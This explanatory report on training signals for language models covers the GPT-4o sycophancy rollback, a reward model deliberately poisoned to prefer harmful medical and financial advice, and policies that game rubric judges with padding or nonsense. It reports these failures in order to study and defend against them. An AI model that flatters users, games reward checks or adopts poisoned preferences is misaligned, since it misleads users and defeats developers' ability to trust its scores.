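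Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while two new signals score the flattering answer higher, one by 0.6 points and the other by 0.5. If the developer adds only one of the new signals, the candid answer still scores higher overall, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.1 points.

OpenAI had run several checks before the release:

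| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

The experts had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the experts' impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

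The user trial was a weak check for flattery. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. One of the new reward signals came from the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so users who rewarded flattery in training would also approve of it in the trial. The expert testers were the only check that didn't depend on users' approval or on prewritten tests.

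The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer users more control over the model's personality. In the longer account, it added that behaviour problems, such as deception or flaws in personality, could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

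The company wrote both accounts and gave no figures for how much each change contributed. Its explanation is plausible, since Lambert describes annotators as liking flattery, and Movva and colleagues found a penalty for refusals on LMArena. A developer can test a policy for sycophancy by asking the same factual question twice, with the user stating the opposite opinion the second time. If the answer changes with the opinion, the policy is agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy.

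### When a narrow fault spreads

Benchmarks can also miss a reward model that prefers harmful advice. Puri and Prakash trained the Skywork model from the table above on 1,000 extra pairs about either medicine or finance. In each pair, the label favoured plausible but harmful advice over sound advice. They then tested it on pairs written by a different language model, covering eight subjects.

Before this training, the reward model never scored the harmful answer above the sound one. After the medical training, it scored the harmful answer higher in 86 percent of pairs on the seven other subjects, including law, home repairs and computer security. After the financial training, the figure was 97 percent. A control model trained on 1,000 medical pairs that favoured the more polite of two sound answers scored the harmful answer higher in about 10 percent of all pairs. Its average gap in score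 between sound and harmful advice also shrank from 37 points to 3.

The RewardBench 2 scores showed little sign of the tampering. The average fell from 83.8 to 79.0 after the financial training and to 78.5 after the medical training, still above that of another respected reward model that nobody had tampered with. The safety score fell by 7 and 11 points, which a developer might notice when comparing the new model with the original but not when looking at the new model alone.

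The effect was weaker on eight broad, open-ended questions, where the two models preferred harmful answers in 17 and 37 percent of pairs. The rate varied widely between questions. After the financial training, it was 90 percent for a question about a husband, 68 percent for one about making a quick buck, and 3 percent for one about historical figures. Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models on the same data. With DPO, one came to favour harmful answers in about 70 percent of pairs and the other in about 30 percent, but neither wrote harmful answers when asked general questions. The comparison is rough, because a language model doesn't score answers, so the researchers used the probability of each answer instead.

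These figures describe the reward models' choices, and a policy trained with those models might behave differently. Nobody is likely to mislabel 1,000 pairs this consistently by accident, but many developers download reward models from public websites, where someone could publish a corrupted one. Anyone who uses a downloaded model, or trains it further on a narrow subject, should test it on harmful and sound answers from several unrelated subjects, and compare the size of the gaps between their scores as well as the ranking.

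### Labels, reward model or optimiser?

A bad policy doesn't by itself show that the preference signal was bad. Wang, Ou and colleagues point out that unstable training can make a good reward model look poor. To find the cause, the developer repeats the run with one part changed and judges each result by the same trusted measure.

| Change | What stays the same | A clear improvement points to |
|---|---|---|
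| Use trusted labels for the same pairs | Reward model design and optimiser | The original labels |
| Use a larger reward model, or one built from the policy's own starting model | Labels and optimiser | The original reward model |
| Pick the best of 16 responses instead of training | Labels and reward model | The optimiser, or too much training |
| Train with DPO | Labels | The reward model or the optimiser |

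For the first test, the developer can relabel a few thousand pairs instead of the whole dataset, then train one reward model on the original labels for those pairs and another on the trusted ones. The sample should be well above 2,000 comparisons, because Gao and colleagues' reward models learned almost nothing from fewer. To test the optimiser directly, the developer can run it on a task with known answers, such as arithmetic. If the policy doesn't improve on that task, the problem is in the training code or its settings.

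The PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues illustrate this reasoning. DPO on the same preference data raised the policy's average by about six points, so the labels were usable. Mismatched reward models did well at picking the best of 16 responses, so their scores worked on the starting policy's outputs. The reward models failed only when PPO trained the policy on those scores. The fault was therefore in the combination of reward model and policy, and testing either one alone would have missed it.

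Testing combinations takes many runs. Two sets of labels, two reward models and two optimisers make eight combinations, and training each with three random seeds makes 24 runs. The repeats are necessary because runs with the same setup can differ by as much as the effect being measured. When Song and colleagues trained twice on the same repaired data, the results differed by nearly that much. A developer who can't do 24 runs can use a smaller model, or start with the combination that is about to go into the product, which is where the fault appeared in OpenAI's case.

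## Choosing between comparisons, tests and written criteria

If these experiments show that a policy is bad because of its labels, a developer can collect better comparisons or train on another signal. The main alternatives are automated tests, rubrics that a model uses to grade outputs, and general principles that a model applies. All three are easier to inspect than a file of labels, but a policy can exploit any of them.

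### Tests a program can run

A verifiable reward comes from a check on the output, such as a unit test or a known answer. For example, if the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, the policy might write eight programs, and a script would run each one on lists with known medians. Suppose two programs pass every test and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm in several of the experiments below, compares each reward with the average for the same prompt, here 0.25. Before rescaling, the passing programs are 0.75 above the average and the failing ones 0.25 below it, so training makes the passing programs more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

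Tests can check a program that computes medians without anyone judging its output, because nobody disputes that the median of 3, 1 and 2 is 2. But if every list in the tests is already sorted, a program that returns the middle item without sorting will pass them all.

### Rubrics a model grades

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers questions without a single checkable answer. A language model reads each question with a reference answer and writes a list of criteria, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, a judge model decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. A test is a special case of this method with only one criterion.

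One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis needs in the first four hours. The formula gives 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The table applies their criteria and weights to two invented answers. The short one gives the calculation and the right dose, while the long one explains everything well but recommends 400 mEq.

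| Criterion | Weight | Short answer, right dose | Long answer, wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only part | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's measurements | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids the overcorrection pitfall | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
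| Reward | | 68% | 81% |

The long answer scores higher because its explanations add more points than the wrong dose takes away. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score, which gave the best results overall. The judge then decides how much each criterion counts, so a reader can no longer work out the reward from the rubric.

### Principles a model applies

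A written principle applies to many questions, whereas a rubric is specific to one. The best-known method that uses such principles is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025) gives "Choose the response that is most helpful, harmless, and honest" as an example of a Constitutional AI principle.

Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's private messages, and the model drafts instructions. It criticises the draft under the principle, noting that the instructions would help the user invade the partner's privacy, and writes a revision that declines and suggests raising the worry with the partner. Training teaches the model to write such revisions from the start. In a second stage, Constitutional AI still trains on comparisons, but an AI judge makes them by applying the written principles to pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning then uses the judge's choices.

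The example principle doesn't cover cases where the helpful answer is also the harmful one, so the judge has to decide. Ball found that models agreed on 67 percent of critiques made under principles of this kind. His method, CAPE, replaces such principles where possible with rules that a program can check, such as "recommend only drugs on the hospital's approved list". The program finds violations, the system corrects them, and the model trains on the corrected outputs. Agreement on the programmed rules was 99.7 percent, as expected when a program applies them.

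*Open Rubric System* (2026) leaves more room for judgement. A judge compares each pair of responses using specific criteria, which must follow a general written standard that the paper calls a meta-rubric.

### The case against comparisons

A preference label doesn't record why one answer was preferred, so a reward model trained on labels that favour the short bicarbonate answer may learn to reward brevity instead of the right dose. If a doctor objects to the 150 mEq figure in the rubric, the developer can change one line and regrade every response. In a preference dataset, someone has to find every label that the old figure influenced.

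Ball also argues that disagreement between annotators sets a ceiling on accuracy that more computing power can't raise. He asked five annotators about 500 model outputs, making the question more specific each time:

| Question | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Is this good medical advice? | 0.42 |
| Does it recommend only approved drugs and flag reasons not to take them? | 0.73 |
| Does a programmed policy report a violation? | 0.98 |

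The study shows that specific questions get more consistent answers, but not that the answers are better, because advice can recommend only approved drugs and still be bad. The ceiling applies only to predicting individual labels. With enough labels, a developer can still learn what share of people prefers each response, which may be what they want to know about a matter of taste.

The argument for written criteria is strongest where a standard already exists and annotators are guessing at it. For example, a hospital with a list of approved drugs should use the list directly rather than pay people to compare prescriptions so that a model can infer it.

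### What written criteria leave out

Many answers are hard to check automatically, even in technical subjects. Ball cites Su and colleagues (2025), who found that simple rules could verify the answers to only 60 percent of mathematical problems and 45 percent of complex questions from several fields.

Policies can also pass a check with nonsense. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. One response mixed a little Spanish with Chinese characters and stray code. The checking program gave it 100 out of 100, the same score as a correct translation. An AI judge using the checklist gave it 0, so using both was safer than using the program alone.

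Judges make mistakes with rubrics too. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 25 steps, three stronger models rechecked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. All three rejected 39 percent of these marks at first and 65 percent by the end. With a better training judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. In a third of the cases the researchers classified, the criterion required several things and the judge marked it as met when the response satisfied only some of them. In the bicarbonate example, such a judge might accept a response that gives "150 mEq" but omits the four hours.

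*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar check during training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses. A constant gap between their scores may only mean that one judge is stricter, but a widening gap suggests the policy is learning to score well with the training judge in particular. Because both judges use the same rubric, neither can detect what the rubric omits.

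*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the damage from such omissions. It trained small models on medical rubrics, then graded them on "coverage" and "appropriateness". The coverage grade used detailed criteria like those in training. The appropriateness grade used physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

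| Medical policy (4 billion parameters) | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, all or nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The policy trained on the weighted sum responded to "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Two AI judges that were given no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66 percent of pairs and the other in 94 percent. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same reversal even with a strong training judge. These results are a good reason to keep comparisons as a check on training, even when the developer uses a rubric as the reward.

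Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to rubrics that fail to mention faults such as irrelevance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum, because grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. But even the best version stayed well below the untrained model on the physicians' criteria, so both explanations are probably partly right.

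Grouping criteria can also make a response lose too much credit for omitting something optional. Suppose the bicarbonate rubric has one group for the calculation and another for the treatment, and a response must meet every criterion in a group to earn any of that group's weight. The long answer's score then falls from 81 to 51 percent because it loses the whole treatment group, but the short answer's score falls to zero because it skips an explanation in each group. A developer who uses groups should therefore keep optional criteria out of them.

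The harm also depends on the task. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue but rose by 16 in writing, where both judges almost always preferred the trained policy's answers. The paper has no explanation yet for why writing improved.

### Rubrics and tests against preference rewards

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* contains one of the most direct comparisons between written criteria and preference reward models. A 72-billion-parameter model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 user instructions and graded pairs of responses against it, with help from checking programs. A 7-billion-parameter model was then trained with DPO to prefer the higher-scoring response in each pair. Other copies of the 7-billion-parameter model were trained on pairs ranked by two leading preference reward models.

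| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork reward model | ArmoRM reward model | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench (requirements met) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard (style-controlled) | 42.8 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 37.1 |

Checklists scored highest on the first two benchmarks, which count how many of the user's requirements a response meets. The Skywork model scored highest on the last two, where a judge chooses the better answer. Each signal did best on tests that resemble it, so the paper's title is too strong. The checklist policy was the only one that improved on every benchmark, which matters to a developer who can't predict what users will ask for. All the policies trained on pairs, so the experiment compares ways of labelling them and doesn't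 show that comparisons are a bad format. The grading also took a lot of computation, about four days on eight high-end graphics processors.

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with judges that score a response from 1 to 10. This is a weaker test because it did not include a preference reward model. On 1,000 health conversations, the policy trained on plain scores reached 23.9 percent. Showing the scoring judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7 percent, about the same as the 32.0 percent reached with model-written rubrics that used no reference answer. Model-written rubrics based on a reference answer reached 35.9 percent, and human-written rubrics did no better, at 34.8 percent.

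Ball reports 81 percent fewer violations with CAPE than with DPO across six fields. The result comes from a company's own preprint, and it measures how well models comply with written policies, which is what CAPE trains them to do.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, 2025) finds that reasoning learned from test rewards carries over poorly to open-ended tasks such as meal plans and essay outlines. Training the model to reason before answering, with a preference reward model scoring its answers, raised scores on three chat benchmarks by 3 to 7 points.

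### What developers have disclosed

Ball's summary of DeepSeek's published work describes two ways to train reasoning without preferences. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with rule-based rewards, using correct answers in mathematics and compiler feedback in programming. Proofs have no single answer to match, so DeepSeekMath-V2 used a model that grades them against an explicit rubric, plus a further check for whether the grader had invented faults.

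Developers have continued to use preferences to train general assistants. The checklist paper, which includes work done at Apple, described RLHF in 2025 as an almost universal stage after a model has learned to imitate good answers. The GPT-4o update that year also based part of its reward on users' feedback. Leading models probably still learn mathematics and code mainly from tests, and conversational manner partly from preferences, but nobody outside the companies can say how much each contributes.

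### Combining the signals

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one experiment in which tests for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better together than either did alone. In another, rubrics penalised faulty reasoning steps that a test would have rewarded because they led to a right answer. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) adds an overall score to rubrics and code checks, so a response can lose points for a fault that no criterion covers.

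Developers can also derive rubrics from comparisons. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes a rubric for the prompt and another uses it to judge two responses. Training rewards both models when the verdict matches the preference label. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) has the judge score each response separately and checks whether the preferred one scores higher. If annotators favoured long answers, a rubric that includes "thorough detail" as a criterion will predict their labels well, so the rubric will keep their bias. However, a reader can find that criterion in the rubric and delete it.

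Comparisons can also repair a written reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's formula and learn a correction to add to it. In CoastRunners, for example, the formula might give 120 points for circling the lagoon and 100 for finishing the race, while a person prefers finishing. The correction could raise the score for finishing or lower the score for circling. The method favours lowering, because most reward hacking comes from formulas that score some behaviour too highly. Where the formula already ranks a pair correctly, the method tries not to change it.

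The method finds faults in the designer's reward formula by comparing the behaviour that the current formula produces with that of an older or simpler policy, and it repeats this after each correction. On benchmarks designed to provoke reward hacking, it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. It therefore suits robots and other control tasks in which the designer's formula is mostly right.

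Some facts are expensive to check. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade a model's corrections of its own false claims, then trained small classifiers to predict those grades from the model's internal activity. The classifiers cost about a ninetieth as much to run as Gemini. Their predictions, together with a judge's scores for clarity and relevance, supplied the reward. The complete system produced 58 percent fewer false claims, but only 10 of those 58 points came from the policy making fewer errors in the first place. The rest came from the policy retracting or correcting claims while it was answering.

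### Matching the signal to the task

The table gives a starting point for each of the four kinds of task. Most real assistants face all four, so their developers need several signals and have to decide how much weight to give each.

| Kind of task | Signal | Check available | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answer, such as a program | Tests, with a rubric if the reasoning matters | New tests that the policy never trained on | The policy passes the tests but neglects whatever they don't cover |
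| Expert judgement, such as a treatment plan | A rubric based on experts' answers, with the decisive criteria grouped | Experts compare answers without seeing the rubric | Padding hides a wrong decision, or the rubric omits a serious fault |
| Taste, such as the tone of a speech | Comparisons by the intended audience | Repeated pairs, and fresh readers who compare the policy before and after training | The policy learns to flatter, or writes only for the majority |
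| Contested value, such as how to discuss abortion | Principles from a panel with authority to decide, and the panel's comparisons on hard cases | The panel reviews a sample of the judge's decisions, and outsiders read the principles | The judge settles conflicts that the panel never considered, or the majority overrules a minority |
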